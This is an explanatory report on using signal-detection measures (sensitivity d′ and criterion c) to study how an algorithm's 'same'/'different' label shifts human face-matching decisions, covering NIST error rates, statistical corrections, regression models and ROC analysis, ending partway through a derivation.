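# Signal-detection measures of how an algorithm's label affects human face matching: sensitivity (d′) and criterion (c)

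## Matching faces with an algorithm's verdict on the screen

Face matching is the task of deciding whether two images show the same person. Border officers do it when they compare a traveller with a passport photograph, as do passport offices checking applications and bank clerks and shop assistants checking identity cards. The faces are usually unfamiliar. Because both faces are in view at once, *Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages* distinguishes face matching from face recognition, which means identifying a known person from memory.

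Increasingly, software compares the two images first and shows its verdict, "same" or "different", on a screen before the person answers. This verdict is called the *label*. Researchers who study how labels affect people's answers often use two measures from signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions on uncertain evidence. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", measures how well someone tells match pairs (two photographs of the same person) from mismatch pairs (photographs of two different people). The criterion, c, measures how far someone leans towards one of the two answers.

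### How well people do without help

Face matching is harder than people expect. *Matching Faces Against the Clock* reports routine error rates of 10% to 20% under near-ideal conditions (good frontal photographs taken on the same day, with neutral expressions), and higher rates with photographs from identity documents. Accuracy is much lower with harder sets of images, averaging 66% to 68% across the three experiments in *Individual differences in the detection, matching and memory of faces*. *Effects of time pressure and time passage on face-matching accuracy* notes that even a small error rate is a problem at border control because of the number of travellers.

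Years on the job do not seem to improve face matching. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*, White, Kemp and colleagues (2014) gave 30 officers at the Sydney passport office a standard test of 40 pairs, the Glasgow Face Matching Test. The officers averaged 79.2%, against a general-population norm of 81.3% (the difference was not statistically significant), and length of service did not predict their scores. Individuals differed a great deal. Across the study's tests, some people made no errors and many scored below 70%. Selecting people who are good at the task therefore looks more promising than relying on experience, and *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* is consistent with this. On one difficult test of pairs, students scored 82%, forensic examiners 90%, and "super-recognisers", people with exceptional face skills, 97%, although only seven super-recognisers took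 part.

### From two images to a label

A face-matching algorithm locates the face in each image and converts it into a list of numbers, called a template, that describes its appearance. It then compares the two templates to produce a similarity score. Somebody must choose a threshold to turn this score into a label. Pairs that score above the threshold are labelled "same", and pairs that score below it are labelled "different". Raising the threshold lets fewer impostors through but turns away more rightful passport holders, and lowering it does the opposite, while the scores stay the same.

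Because of this trade-off, a single percentage cannot state an algorithm's accuracy. Patrick Grother, a computer scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), makes the point in Route Fifty's *How NIST helps facial recognition make better matches* (2018). He uses two numbers. The false match rate is the share of mismatch pairs that the algorithm labels "same", and the false non-match rate is the share of match pairs that it labels "different". NIST tests commercial algorithms on both, in a programme now called the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation. (Older papers call it the Face Recognition Vendor Test; NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations* records the change of name.)

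Biometric Update's *NIST FRTE 1:1 face verification results reveal wide accuracy gaps across applications* summarises NIST's latest one-to-one results, from the updates of 6 October and 6 November 2026. In one test, algorithms compare visa photographs with images from border crossings, at a threshold that accepts one mismatch pair in a million. The two best algorithms miss 0.14% of match pairs at this threshold. Neurotechnology's *FRTE 1:1 Verification* (2026), from a vendor with its own algorithm in the ranking, gives a median miss rate of 0.78% across developers in October. Biometric Update's *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation* reports that NIST is about to require newcomers to its separate evaluation of database searches to miss no more than 2.5% of match pairs on this test, and that roughly three in ten algorithms fail to meet this limit.

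Poor images reduce accuracy far more than the choice of vendor does. At self-service kiosks, where travellers may not face the camera, most of the leading algorithms miss about 4% of match pairs, and Neurotechnology puts the median at 13.17%. The sources give different false-match rates for the kiosk figures, with Neurotechnology listing one in 100,000 and Biometric Update one in a million. An earlier Biometric Update article, *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (2026), also reports 0.53% for an algorithm that is missing from the later ranking. The same article shows that error rates differ between groups of people, so a label can deserve more trust for one traveller than for another. For more than 97% of the algorithms in the September results, the regional group with the largest disparity was West African. For similar shares, women fared worse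 than men, and people over 65 fared worse than other age groups.

These error rates are much lower than the human ones, but the comparison slightly favors the software. A real impostor would choose the passport of someone who looks like him, whereas NIST makes its mismatch pairs by comparing everyone's template with everyone else's, excluding only pairs of different sex, so most pairs show two people who look nothing alike.

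People are still needed partly because of the number of cases. If a million rightful holders pass through a system that misses 0.14% of match pairs, 1,400 of them get the label "different", and someone has to look at them. *Solving the Border Control Problem* reports that when the software at an electronic passport gate fails, the traveller goes directly to an officer. Staff also supervise the gates during normal operation and can override them, according to *Use-inspired basic research on individual differences in face identification*, which cites guidance from the European border agency Frontex.

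When a person makes the final decision, that person's errors limit the accuracy of the whole system. The clearest measurement of this comes from a related task, one-to-many search, in which software returns a list of candidates from a database and a person picks the right one or rejects them all. *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* reports that students made errors on more than half of these lists, and that passport officers who used the software every day did no better. It concludes that such a system is about half as accurate in use as its algorithm is in benchmark tests.

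### Automation bias and the trouble with percentages

People can ignore a good label or trust it too much. *Automation bias* means giving an automated system's output more weight than its reliability warrants. Someone who is right 80% of the time is sensible to defer to a label that is right 99% of the time, so following a label is not in itself automation bias. When the output is useful, it is hard to show that people give it too much weight.

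One way around the difficulty is to make the algorithm's output uninformative. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (2025) did this with 149 online participants, who compared a suspect's face from a surveillance camera with three candidates. Each candidate was shown with a randomly assigned "biometric confidence score" of 98, 90 or 84. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the candidate with the 98 as most like the suspect (4.21 on average), followed by those with the 90 (3.58) and the 84 (3.20). Participants thus gave some weight to scores that deserved none, though they had no way of knowing that the scores were random.

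Most experiments on one-to-one matching use labels that are usually right, and the percentage of correct answers is the natural measure to report. But automation bias can go completely undetected in that percentage. For example, two screeners, Ana and Ben, might each judge 100 match pairs and 100 mismatch pairs. Ana answers "same" to 90 of the match pairs and 40 of the mismatch pairs, while Ben answers "same" to 60 and 10. Both get 150 of 200 right, or 75%. However, Ana would let through 40 of every 100 impostors, compared with 10 for Ben, and Ben would stop 40 of every 100 rightful holders, compared with 10 for Ana.

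Now suppose both sets of answers are Ben's. On Monday he works alone and answers as above. On Tuesday a faulty system labels every pair "same", and he gives the answers Ana gave. He gets 30 more match pairs right and 30 more mismatch pairs wrong. The label has changed at least 60 of his 200 answers, but his score is still 75%.

### Two curves and a cut-off

Signal detection theory separates what the percentage mixes together. It assumes that every pair of faces produces some degree of felt similarity, which can be pictured as a point on a line from "nothing alike" on the left to "identical" on the right. Match pairs fall at different points because a change of lighting, a beard or ten years between photographs can make one person look like two, and because the viewer's perception varies from moment to moment. Mismatch pairs vary too, since some strangers look alike. Plotting how often each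 degree of similarity occurs gives two overlapping bell curves, with the mismatch curve to the left of the match curve. The simplest version of the theory assumes that both are normal distributions with the same spread.

The viewer cannot see which curve a pair came from, so he judges by felt similarity, answering "same" above some cut-off and "different" below it. A match pair above the cut-off is a *hit*, and a mismatch pair above it is a *false alarm*. The hit rate, H, is the share of match pairs that are hits, and the false alarm rate, F, is the share of mismatch pairs that are false alarms. The other two rates follow from these. He wrongly answers "different" to 1 − H of the match pairs and correctly answers "different" to 1 − F of the mismatch pairs. An algorithm with a similarity score and a threshold has the same structure, with a false match rate equal to its F and a false non-match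 rate equal to its 1 − H.

To get from the two rates back to the curves one needs the function z, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. It turns a proportion into a distance in standard deviations: z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Put the zero of the similarity line halfway between the two peaks. If d′ is the distance between the peaks, the match curve peaks at d′/2 and the mismatch curve at −d′/2. Call the position of the cut-off c. Then

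z(H) = d′/2 − c  and  z(F) = −d′/2 − c.

Subtracting the second equation from the first, and then adding the two, gives both measures:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

A d′ of zero means that the curves coincide and the viewer cannot tell match pairs from mismatch pairs. In this report, c is positive when the person leans towards "different" and negative when they lean towards "same". Some papers drop the minus sign from the formula for c or count "different" as the positive answer, and either choice reverses the sign. Leaning one way is not necessarily a mistake, since a screener may have good reason to fear one kind of error more than the other.

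For Ana, z(0.90) is 1.28 and z(0.40) is −0.25, so her d′ is 1.53 and her c is −0.51. Ben has the same d′, but his c is 0.51. A third screener, Cleo, also scores 75% but doesn't lean toward either answer.

| Screener | H | F | Correct | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.90 | 0.40 | 75% | 1.53 | −0.51 |
| Ben | 0.60 | 0.10 | 75% | 1.53 | +0.51 |
| Cleo | 0.75 | 0.25 | 75% | 1.35 | 0 |

Ana and Ben tell faces apart equally well and differ only in where they put the cut-off. Cleo tells faces apart slightly less well, but she reaches the same percentage because her cut-off is in the middle, which gives the highest percentage her ability allows.

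Real screeners show opposite leanings too. In one of the tests that White and colleagues ran, passport officers compared live visitors with photographs on a laptop. They wrongly rejected 6% of the valid photographs and accepted 14% of the fraudulent ones. In a later test, officers and students compared pairs of photographs, some of them two years apart or more, and were right on 70.9% of match pairs and 89.4% of mismatch pairs. White and colleagues reported percentages only, but their averages imply a d′ of roughly 2.6 and a c of −0.24 for the live test, and a d′ of 1.8 and a c of +0.35 for the photographs. (Averages over a group are a rough basis for either measure.)

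The rise in c in the second test does not by itself prove that people had become more suspicious, because c measures the cut-off relative to the two curves, and the curves can move. White and colleagues suggest that as a photograph ages, it looks less like its owner but no more like anybody else. The match curve therefore shifts to the left while the mismatch curve stays where it is. The midpoint between them also shifts left, and because c is the distance from that midpoint to the viewer's cut-off, c rises even if the cut-off has not moved. The false alarm rates of 14% and 10.6% support this explanation, since they place the cut-off at nearly the same distance from the mismatch curve in both tests.

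An algorithm's label could change either d′ or c. It might send people back to the ears or the jawline, so that they separate match pairs from mismatch pairs better, which would move the curves apart and raise d′. Or the faces might look the same to them as before, but the label might make them readier to give the answer on the screen, which would move the cut-off, c. The experiment with random confidence scores cannot distinguish these effects, because people may give a higher similarity rating without seeing a closer likeness. A label that is usually right is also evidence about the pair, so someone who merely copies it will appear to have become better at telling faces apart.

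## Estimating d′ and c from "same" and "different" answers

Estimating d′ and c begins with counting answers. In *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*, Carragher and Hancock (2022) had each participant judge 84 pairs of faces unaided, 42 match and 42 mismatch. Participants then judged another 84 pairs, and some of the participants saw a label on the screen for these. A test of this length is typical enough to use as a worked example.

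Suppose that one participant, Dana, judges 84 such pairs alone. She answers "same" to 30 of the 42 match pairs and to 8 of the 42 mismatch pairs. Her hit rate is 30/42, or 0.714, and her false alarm rate is 8/42, or 0.190. The function z (NORM.S.INV in a spreadsheet) turns these into 0.566 and −0.876, so

d′ = 0.566 − (−0.876) = 1.44

c = −½ × (0.566 − 0.876) = 0.16

Dana got 64 of the 84 pairs right, or 76%, and she seems to lean slightly towards "different".

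### How much 84 answers can settle

If Dana took another test of the same difficulty, she would probably not give exactly 30 and 8 "same" answers again. A proportion p based on N answers has a sampling variance of p(1 − p)/N. To carry this over to z, one needs to know how fast z changes as p changes. A small change in p moves z by that change divided by φ, the height of the standard normal curve at z. Squaring this factor gives

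variance of z(p) ≈ p(1 − p) / (N × φ²)

*The sampling distribution of d'* (Miller, 1996) credits this approximation to Gourevitch and Galanter (1967). For Dana's hit rate, φ is 0.340 and the variance is 0.042. For her false alarm rate, φ is 0.272 and the variance is 0.050. The two rates come from different pairs, so their errors are independent and the variances add to 0.092. The standard error of d′ is the square root of this, about 0.30. The formula for c halves the sum of the two z values, so the standard error of c is half that of d′, about 0.15.

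A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, so Dana's true d′ could lie anywhere between about 0.85 and 2.04. With the cut-off exactly in the middle, a screener would get 66% of answers correct at the lower value, which is poor, and 85% at the higher value, which is rather good. The interval for c runs from −0.14 to 0.45. It includes zero, so Dana may not lean towards "different" at all.

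These intervals tend to be slightly too narrow. Miller calculated the exact distribution of d′ from the probability of every possible combination of hits and false alarms. When the true d′ is 1.5, the approximation understates the variance by about 12% with 32 pairs of each kind and by about 5% with 64. Miller considers the resulting confidence intervals quite accurate with at least 50 to 100 pairs of each kind.

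It is harder to tell whether a label has changed Dana's answers. If she judges 84 pairs alone and 84 with labels, each estimate of d′ has an error of about 0.30, and the difference between them has an error of about 0.43. Her d′ would have to change by 0.84, or her c by 0.42, for the change to be distinguishable from chance variation. That change in d′ is roughly equivalent to going from 76% to 87% correct. Halving the errors would take four times as many pairs, which few people would be willing to judge.

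Experiments address this by testing many people. With 40 participants like Dana, the sampling error in their average d′ falls to about 0.05. Real differences between people add to the uncertainty of the average, and the formula above omits them, so researchers estimate a group's standard error from the spread of the individual values. Such an experiment can show an average effect, but it remains a weak basis for saying that a particular participant follows labels too readily.

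### Perfect scores

The formula for d′ gives no finite value when someone gives the same answer to every pair of one kind. The normal curve extends forever in both directions, so z(1) is plus infinity and z(0) is minus infinity. Someone whose true hit rate is 0.95 will answer "same" to all of 42 match pairs about 12% of the time, and to all of 12 match pairs more than half the time.

Sorting pairs by their label makes rates of 0 or 1 almost unavoidable. One of Carragher and Hancock's simulated systems was right on 97.6% of pairs, with a d′ of 3.96 when scored as a person would be. With 84 pairs, this means it mislabelled one match pair and one mismatch pair. The 42 pairs it labelled "same" therefore include only one mismatch pair, so a participant's false alarm rate for them can only be 0 or 1.

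Researchers usually apply one of two corrections. The 1/(2N) rule replaces a rate of 0 with 1/(2N) and a rate of 1 with 1 − 1/(2N), as if the person had given half an answer of the missing kind, and leaves other rates unchanged. The log-linear rule adds 0.5 to each of the four counts ("same" and "different" answers to match and to mismatch pairs), whether or not any of them is zero. The hit rate becomes (hits + 0.5)/(match pairs + 1), and the false alarm rate becomes (false alarms + 0.5)/(mismatch pairs + 1).

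Suppose Dana had answered "same" to all 42 match pairs and, as before, to 8 mismatch pairs. The 1/(2N) rule changes her hit rate to 0.988 and gives a d′ of 3.14, against 3.12 under the log-linear rule. The two values are close, but each depends heavily on an arbitrary half answer. With 41 hits, no correction would be necessary and d′ would be 2.86. The log-linear rule also changes results that need no correction, lowering Dana's original d′ from 1.44 to 1.40.

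Hautus (1995), in *Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects on estimated values*, compared the rules by simulating answers from observers with a true d′ between 0 and 3, using five cut-offs and between 20 and 400 trials. He repeated each combination 10,000 times. The log-linear rule was usually less biased and always erred towards too low a d′, while the 1/(2N) rule could err in either direction. With a true d′ of 3, a false alarm rate of 0.05 and 100 trials, the 1/(2N) rule gave 3.12 on average and the log-linear rule gave 2.98. Brown and White, in *The optimal correction for estimating extreme discriminability*, later examined a range of corrections and recommended adding between 0.25 and 0.5 to all counts. The log-linear rule adds 0.5, the top of that range.

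Hautus found that the bias in estimated d′ grew as the cut-off moved away from the middle. For observers with a true d′ of 1 who answered "yes" to 95% of the noise trials (the equivalent of mismatch pairs), the average estimate under the 1/(2N) rule was only 0.56 after 100 trials. A label that makes people answer "same" nearly every time could therefore seem to impair their ability to tell faces apart when it has only moved their cut-off. The log-linear rule reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

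Excluding people with perfect scores doesn't solve the problem either, because they tend to be more able. Miller calculated that with a true d′ of 3 and 16 pairs of each kind, the remaining estimates average 2.65.

The size of the bias also depends on the number of trials, which makes it risky to compare a condition with many trials to one with few. Miller simulated 5,000 experiments in which everyone had the same d′ of 2.56, but half of the participants judged 20 pairs of each kind and the other half judged 80. A standard significance test wrongly found a higher d′ in the group with fewer trials 8.8% of the time, when it should have done so 2.5% of the time. Any study of an accurate algorithm has a similar imbalance, because the algorithm labels far more pairs correctly than incorrectly. *A guide to measuring expert performance in forensic pattern matching* (Robson, Searston and colleagues,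 2024) recommends using equal numbers of match and mismatch pairs, and as many pairs as is practical. This helps with the overall estimates, but it doesn't correct the imbalance between correct and incorrect labels unless the researcher also makes the algorithm less accurate.

### Averaging over people

For a group of participants, researchers can compute d′ for each person and average the results, or average the hit and false alarm rates and compute a single d′ from them. The second method has the advantage that the averaged rates are rarely 0 or 1, but it tends to give a lower d′.

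Ana and Ben, the screeners with opposite leanings, show why. Both have a d′ of 1.53. Their hit rates of 0.90 and 0.60 average 0.75, and their false alarm rates of 0.40 and 0.10 average 0.25. Those are Cleo's rates, which give a d′ of 1.35. The averaged rates therefore describe a screener who is less able than either Ana or Ben and leans neither way.

The loss occurs because z gets steeper towards 0 and 1. Ana's hit rate is 0.15 above the average and Ben's is 0.15 below, but on the z scale Ana is 0.61 above z(0.75) and Ben only 0.42 below. Only averaging after the conversion keeps Ana's extra distance. The same happens with the false alarm rates at the other end of the scale.

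There is a neat formula for the simplest case. If everyone has the same d′ and their cut-offs follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the averaged rates give

d′ from averaged rates = d′ / √(1 + σ²)

With σ at 0.5, the result is about 11% too low. Differences in ability have a similar effect. Two unbiased people with d′ values of 1 and 3 have a mean d′ of 2, but the d′ calculated from their averaged hit and false-alarm rates is 1.77.

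This can distort a comparison as well as a single figure. Suppose some participants follow the label "same" almost blindly, while others ignore it. On pairs with that label, participants' cut-offs are further apart than without labels, so σ is larger and the d′ calculated from the averaged rates falls, even if nobody's ability has changed.

In simulations reported in *Calculating estimates of sensitivity from group data* (Hautus, 1997), pooling everyone's answers gave a less biased estimate of d′ than averaging individual values when each person had judged few trials, but a more biased one when each had judged many. The crossover point depended on the true d′, the average criterion and how much the criterion varied. A plausible reason for pooling's advantage with few trials is that short tests produce many perfect scores, and correcting these distorts the individual values more than pooling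 distorts the group estimate.

### One regression for the whole experiment

A probit regression avoids most of these choices. Lawrence DeCarlo showed in *Signal Detection Theory and Generalized Linear Models* (1998) that the equations of signal detection theory are those of a familiar kind of regression, one that predicts the probability of an answer through the normal curve. For an experiment with labels, the model is

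P("same") = Φ(β₀ + β₁M + β₂L + β₃ML + person + pair)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the inverse of z. M is +½ for a match pair and −½ for a mismatch pair. L is +½ if the label reads "same" and −½ if it reads "different". The last two terms, omitted in the next paragraphs, allow for differences between people and between pairs.

Applying z to both sides removes Φ. For pairs with a given label, the model then implies

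z(H) = (β₀ + β₂L) + ½(β₁ + β₃L)

z(F) = (β₀ + β₂L) − ½(β₁ + β₃L)

Subtracting the second line from the first gives d′ = β₁ + β₃L, and adding them and multiplying by −½ gives c = −(β₀ + β₂L). β₁ is the average of the d′ values under the two labels, and −β₀ is the average of the two criteria. β₂ is the criterion shift, c on pairs labelled "different" minus c on pairs labelled "same", and is positive when people's answers shift towards the label. β₃ is d′ on pairs labelled "same" minus d′ on pairs labelled "different".

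To see this with numbers, suppose that Dana's 84 pairs had carried labels after all, assigned at random so that each label appeared on half of the match pairs and half of the mismatch pairs. Her 30 and 8 "same" answers might have divided up like this:

| Label | "Same" answers to match pairs | "Same" answers to mismatch pairs | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "same" | 17 of 21 | 6 of 21 | 1.44 | −0.16 |
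| "different" | 13 of 21 | 2 of 21 | 1.61 | +0.50 |

The regression would give β₁ = 1.53, β₂ = 0.66 and β₃ = −0.17. (The average d′ of 1.53 is higher than the 1.44 from Dana's undivided answers for the same reason as with Ana and Ben. She used two cut-offs, and pooling them costs some d′.)

The criterion shift has a standard error of 0.32, so its 95% interval runs from just above zero to 1.28, and Dana has apparently followed the label. The change in d′ has a standard error of 0.64, twice as large, and its interval runs from −1.42 to 1.08, so her ability to tell faces apart could have fallen or risen by a very large amount. The 2:1 ratio of the errors comes from the ½ in the formula for c and stays the same in larger samples. An experiment that finds a significant criterion shift but no significant change in d′ is therefore weaker evidence about d′ than it seems, and the confidence interval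 deserves more attention than the "not significant" result.

Many published regressions code M and L as 0 and 1 instead of −½ and +½, which changes what the coefficients mean. The intercept is then z(F) for pairs labelled "different", and the label's coefficient is the change in z(F) alone. Getting the criterion shift requires adding half of the product's coefficient to the label's coefficient.

A model with *random effects* treats the participants as a sample from a larger population and estimates how much people vary around the average. Each person can have their own criterion, d′ and criterion shift. Perfect scores need no correction, because the model doesn't compute a separate z for each person. It pulls extreme estimates towards the group average, more strongly for people who have given fewer answers. *Estimating Signal Detection Models with regression using the brms R package* (2017)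 is a step-by-step tutorial on fitting such models for researchers who already know regression.

The model needs random effects for pairs too. Some mismatch pairs show two people who could be siblings, and nearly everybody gets them wrong. If 40 people judge the same 84 pairs, they give 3,360 answers, but a different 84 pairs might have produced a different result. A model without random effects for pairs will understate the uncertainty about how the results apply to faces that were not in the test.

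However, random effects can't repair a design in which labels and pairs are confounded. Carragher and Hancock based most of their simulated systems' mistakes on a real algorithm's similarity ratings, so the wrong labels fell on the pairs that were hardest for that algorithm. This is realistic, but it means that the wrongly and correctly labelled pairs contain different faces, which also affects any comparison between them. An experiment can avoid this by showing the same pairs under opposite labels, as Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin did in 2020.

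A d′ from such a model is also not directly comparable with one from the simple formula. The simple formula includes differences between pairs in the spread of the two curves, whereas the model removes them and measures d′ against the smaller remaining spread. If the pair effects have a standard deviation of 0.75, the model's d′ will be about 1.25 times as large for the same answers. Values from the same analysis can be compared, but a d′ of 1.8 from the model in one study and 1.5 from the simple formula in another may describe equally able people.

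### Confidence ratings and unequal curves

Everything so far assumes that the match and mismatch curves have the same spread. This assumption cannot be tested from one H and one F, because a pair of curves with equal spread can fit any two rates exactly. Testing it requires measuring H and F for the same person at several cut-offs.

Researchers usually collect confidence ratings to get several pairs of hit and false alarm rates. Robson and colleagues, for example, asked fingerprint examiners and novices to rate pairs of prints on a 12-point scale from "sure different" to "sure same", and counted ratings of 7 and above as "same". They could have put the cut-off anywhere else on the scale, and each cut-off has its own hit rate and false alarm rate.

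Suppose Dana had used a scale from 1 ("sure different") to 6 ("sure same"). Six categories allow five cut-offs, and her ratings might have given the results below. The middle row is her earlier split into "same" and "different".

| Ratings counted as "same" | Match pairs (of 42) | Mismatch pairs (of 42) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 14 | 1 | 1.55 |
| 5–6 | 24 | 4 | 1.49 |
| 4–6 | 30 | 8 | 1.44 |
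| 3–6 | 35 | 16 | 1.27 |
| 2–6 | 39 | 28 | 1.03 |

Plotting the hit rate against the false alarm rate for each row gives the *receiver operating characteristic*, or ROC curve. It rises from near the bottom left, where the person calls almost no pairs "same", to the top right, where they call almost all pairs "same". The better the person tells the two kinds of pair apart, the more the curve bulges towards the top left.

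With equal spreads, d′ would be the same in every row apart from chance. Here it falls steadily as the cut-off becomes more lenient, which is what happens when felt similarity varies more among match pairs than among mismatch pairs. To measure this, place the mismatch curve at 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the match curve at μ with a standard deviation of s. For a cut-off at k, z(F) is −k and z(H) is (μ − k)/s. Eliminating k leaves a straight line:

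z(H) = I + S × z(F), with I = μ/s and S = 1/s

The slope S is therefore the spread of the mismatch curve divided by the spread of the match curve. A line through Dana's five points has a slope of about 0.78 and an intercept I of about 1.18. (For real data, analysts would fit the curve by maximum likelihood, because both coordinates contain sampling error.)

The area under the ROC curve sums up performance over all cut-offs. It is the probability that a randomly chosen match pair looks more alike to the viewer than a randomly chosen mismatch pair, so 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect discrimination. The difference between two such similarities has a mean of μ and a standard deviation of √(1 + s²). The probability that it is positive is Φ(μ/√(1 + s²)), and dividing top and bottom by s gives the usual formula:

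Az = Φ(I / √(1 + S²))

Dana's Az is 0.82. Multiplying I/√(1 + S²) by √2, instead of applying Φ to it, gives a related measure called da. This measure is on the same scale as d′ and equals d′ when S is 1. Dana's da is 1.32.

Levi, Rotello and Goshen-Gottstein, in *Stop using d′ and start using da*, argue that researchers should replace d′ with measures of this kind. They study recognition memory, where people say whether they have seen an item before. The slope in that field averages about 0.8, so the curve for old items is 25% wider than the curve for new ones. They simulated thousands of experiments comparing two conditions that differed in criterion but not in sensitivity. A valid measure should produce a significant difference in sensitivity about 5% of the time. The common measures, including d′, did so far more often. Bigger experiments detected the spurious difference more reliably,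 and the rate reached 100% with large samples and many trials. With a few minor exceptions, da was unaffected.

This is a danger in an experiment with labels, where one expects the cut-off to move. With unequal spreads, moving the cut-off so that c rises by some amount changes d′ by that amount times 2(1 − S)/(1 + S), where S is the slope. With a slope of 0.8, this factor is 0.22, so Dana's criterion shift of 0.66 would produce a difference in d′ of 0.15 between the two labels even if she told faces apart equally well under both. The difference in her table was 0.17. Without ratings, a difference of this size would be weak evidence that the label changed sensitivity, whereas a difference of 0.5 or more would be hard to explain in this way unless the slope was very far from 1.

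Face matching may have unequal spreads. Hautus (1995) argues that equal spreads have a sound theoretical basis when people discriminate between two stimuli presented separately, but those would normally be two fixed stimuli, such as two tones. In a face test, the two photographs in a match pair can be taken a few minutes or ten years apart, so match pairs may vary more in similarity than pairs of strangers do. The slope probably depends on the photographs, so it makes sense to measure it for each set.

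With ratings, the analyst can also merge an empty category at the end of the scale with its neighbour, as Hautus points out, and often needs no correction. But a label might change how people use the scale, for instance by making them more confident in an answer they would have given anyway, and such changes will move points along the ROC curve or even bend it.

### Does the viewer judge one pair or two faces?

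The formula d′ = z(H) − z(F) comes from the *yes/no task*, in which a person is given one stimulus and says whether it belongs to a certain category. Applying it to face matching requires one more assumption, that the viewer judges the pair as a single stimulus, with its felt similarity as the only evidence. But the viewer is looking at two faces, and psychophysics has separate models for comparing two things. Neil Macmillan and Douglas Creelman describe the two main ones in their textbook *Detection Theory: A User's Guide*.

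These models were made for experiments with two fixed stimuli, say a lower tone A and a higher tone B. Each trial presents AA, BB, AB or BA, and the listener answers "same" or "different". Here d′ is the distance between the two tones in standard deviations of a single hearing.

In the *independent-observation model*, the listener decides separately whether each tone was A or B, and answers "same" if the two decisions agree. If the listener has no bias, each decision is right with probability p = Φ(d′/2). The final answer is right when both decisions are right or both are wrong, so the share of correct answers is p² + (1 − p)². Dana's 76% correct would require a p of 0.86, and so a d′ of about 2.2.

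The *differencing model* assumes that the listener perceives only how far apart the two tones are, and answers "same" when the difference, in either direction, is smaller than some limit k. The difference between two noisy observations has a standard deviation of √2. The rates are then

H = 2Φ(k/√2) − 1

F = Φ((k − d′)/√2) − Φ((−k − d′)/√2)

Dana's hit rate of 0.714 puts k at 1.51, and her false alarm rate then requires a d′ of about 2.74.

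The same 84 answers thus give a d′ of 1.44, 2.2 or 2.74. The first figure is lower because it is a distance between two kinds of pair, whereas the other two are distances between two individual stimuli. Comparing two stimuli includes the noise of two observations, so the stimuli must be further apart to produce the same score.

The models used for the tone experiments fit face matching badly. The independent-observation model assumes that the viewer knows in advance which two people could appear, but the faces in these tests are unfamiliar. The differencing model is closer to what a viewer could do, but it assumes that all mismatch pairs are equally different and that the two stimuli in a match pair are physically identical, and neither is true of face photographs. The yes/no formula needs only a scale of similarity and a cut-off, and it can score people and algorithms in the same way. Robson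 and colleagues apply this approach to forensic comparison in general, treating same-source pairs as the signal and different-source pairs as the noise.

The choice of model makes little difference when comparing two conditions with the same cut-off, because a lower F at the same H means a higher d′ under all three models. It matters more when the cut-off moves. Suppose that viewers rely on differences, that the two faces of a mismatch pair are a fixed distance of 2.74 apart, and that a label only makes viewers more willing to answer "same". As their hit rate rises from 0.50 to 0.71 to 0.90, the yes/no d′ rises from 1.29 to 1.44 to 1.58. With a wider match curve, d′ falls instead, as in Dana's ratings. A slope S below 1 suggests a wider match curve, and a slope above 1 is what differencing would produce, so confidence ratings collected without labels can indicate whether a change of cut-off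 alone will raise or lower d′ in a given set of pairs.

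## How following a label changes d′ and c

In 1985, Robinson and Sorkin proposed that people respond to a computer's verdict by moving their cut-off. They called this the *contingent-criterion model* because the cut-off depends on what the aid has just reported. Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, describe it as the most common account of how people use aids that give yes-or-no verdicts.

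In the model, the label moves the cut-off but not the match and mismatch curves, which keep their peaks at d′/2 and −d′/2. In the simplest version, a viewer working alone favours neither answer, so his cut-off is at 0. It moves to −δ (delta) after the label "same" and to +δ after the label "different". δ measures how strongly he follows the label, and his criterion shift is 2δ. In the probit regression described earlier, β₂ would be 2δ and β₃ would be zero.

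Perceptual research gives this assumption some support. In *Stimulus expectation alters decision criterion but not sensory signal*, people judged the overall tilt of a group of striped patches, with a cue that pointed to the left or right answer. A model in which the cue moved only the cut-off reproduced the effects of both valid and invalid cues. It also reproduced the effects of cues that came after the patches, but with a larger shift (6° of tilt, against 4° for cues that came before).

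### The same answers sorted three ways

Suppose that a screener called Emil has a d′ of 1.6 and a δ of 0.5. (All figures for Emil are arithmetic from the model, not results of an experiment.) Working alone, he gets 79% of pairs right. With labels, he has four different rates of answering "same":

| | Label "same" | Label "different" |
|---|---|---|
| Match pairs | Φ(0.8 + 0.5) = 0.903 | Φ(0.8 − 0.5) = 0.618 |
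| Mismatch pairs | Φ(−0.8 + 0.5) = 0.382 | Φ(−0.8 − 0.5) = 0.097 |

There are several ways to get one hit rate and one false alarm rate from this table. Sorting by label takes one column at a time. Sorting by correctness takes the diagonals, because a "same" label is right for a match pair and wrong for a mismatch pair. Pooling averages each row, giving more weight to the label that those pairs received more often. The results look like three different people:

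| Sorting | Pairs | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By label | Labelled "same" | 0.903 | 0.382 | 1.6 | −0.5 |
| By label | Labelled "different" | 0.618 | 0.097 | 1.6 | +0.5 |
| By correctness | Rightly labelled | 0.903 | 0.097 | 2.6 | 0 |
| By correctness | Wrongly labelled | 0.618 | 0.382 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Pooled | All, algorithm 93% accurate | 0.883 | 0.117 | 2.4 | 0 |
| Pooled | All, algorithm 50% accurate | 0.761 | 0.239 | 1.4 | 0 |

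Only the first two rows describe Emil correctly. His d′ is 1.6 throughout, and the label shifts his c by half a standard deviation in either direction. When the same answers are sorted by whether the label was correct, wrong labels seem to remove most of his sensitivity, and he seems to have no bias.

This happens with any d′ and any pair of cut-offs. Call the cut-off after the label "same" *a* and the cut-off after the label "different" *b*. Rightly labelled match pairs carry the label "same", and rightly labelled mismatch pairs carry the label "different", so

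z(H) = d′/2 − a  and  z(F) = −d′/2 − b

and the apparent d′ is d′ + (b − a). For wrongly labelled pairs, the cut-offs change places:

z(H) = d′/2 − b  and  z(F) = −d′/2 − a

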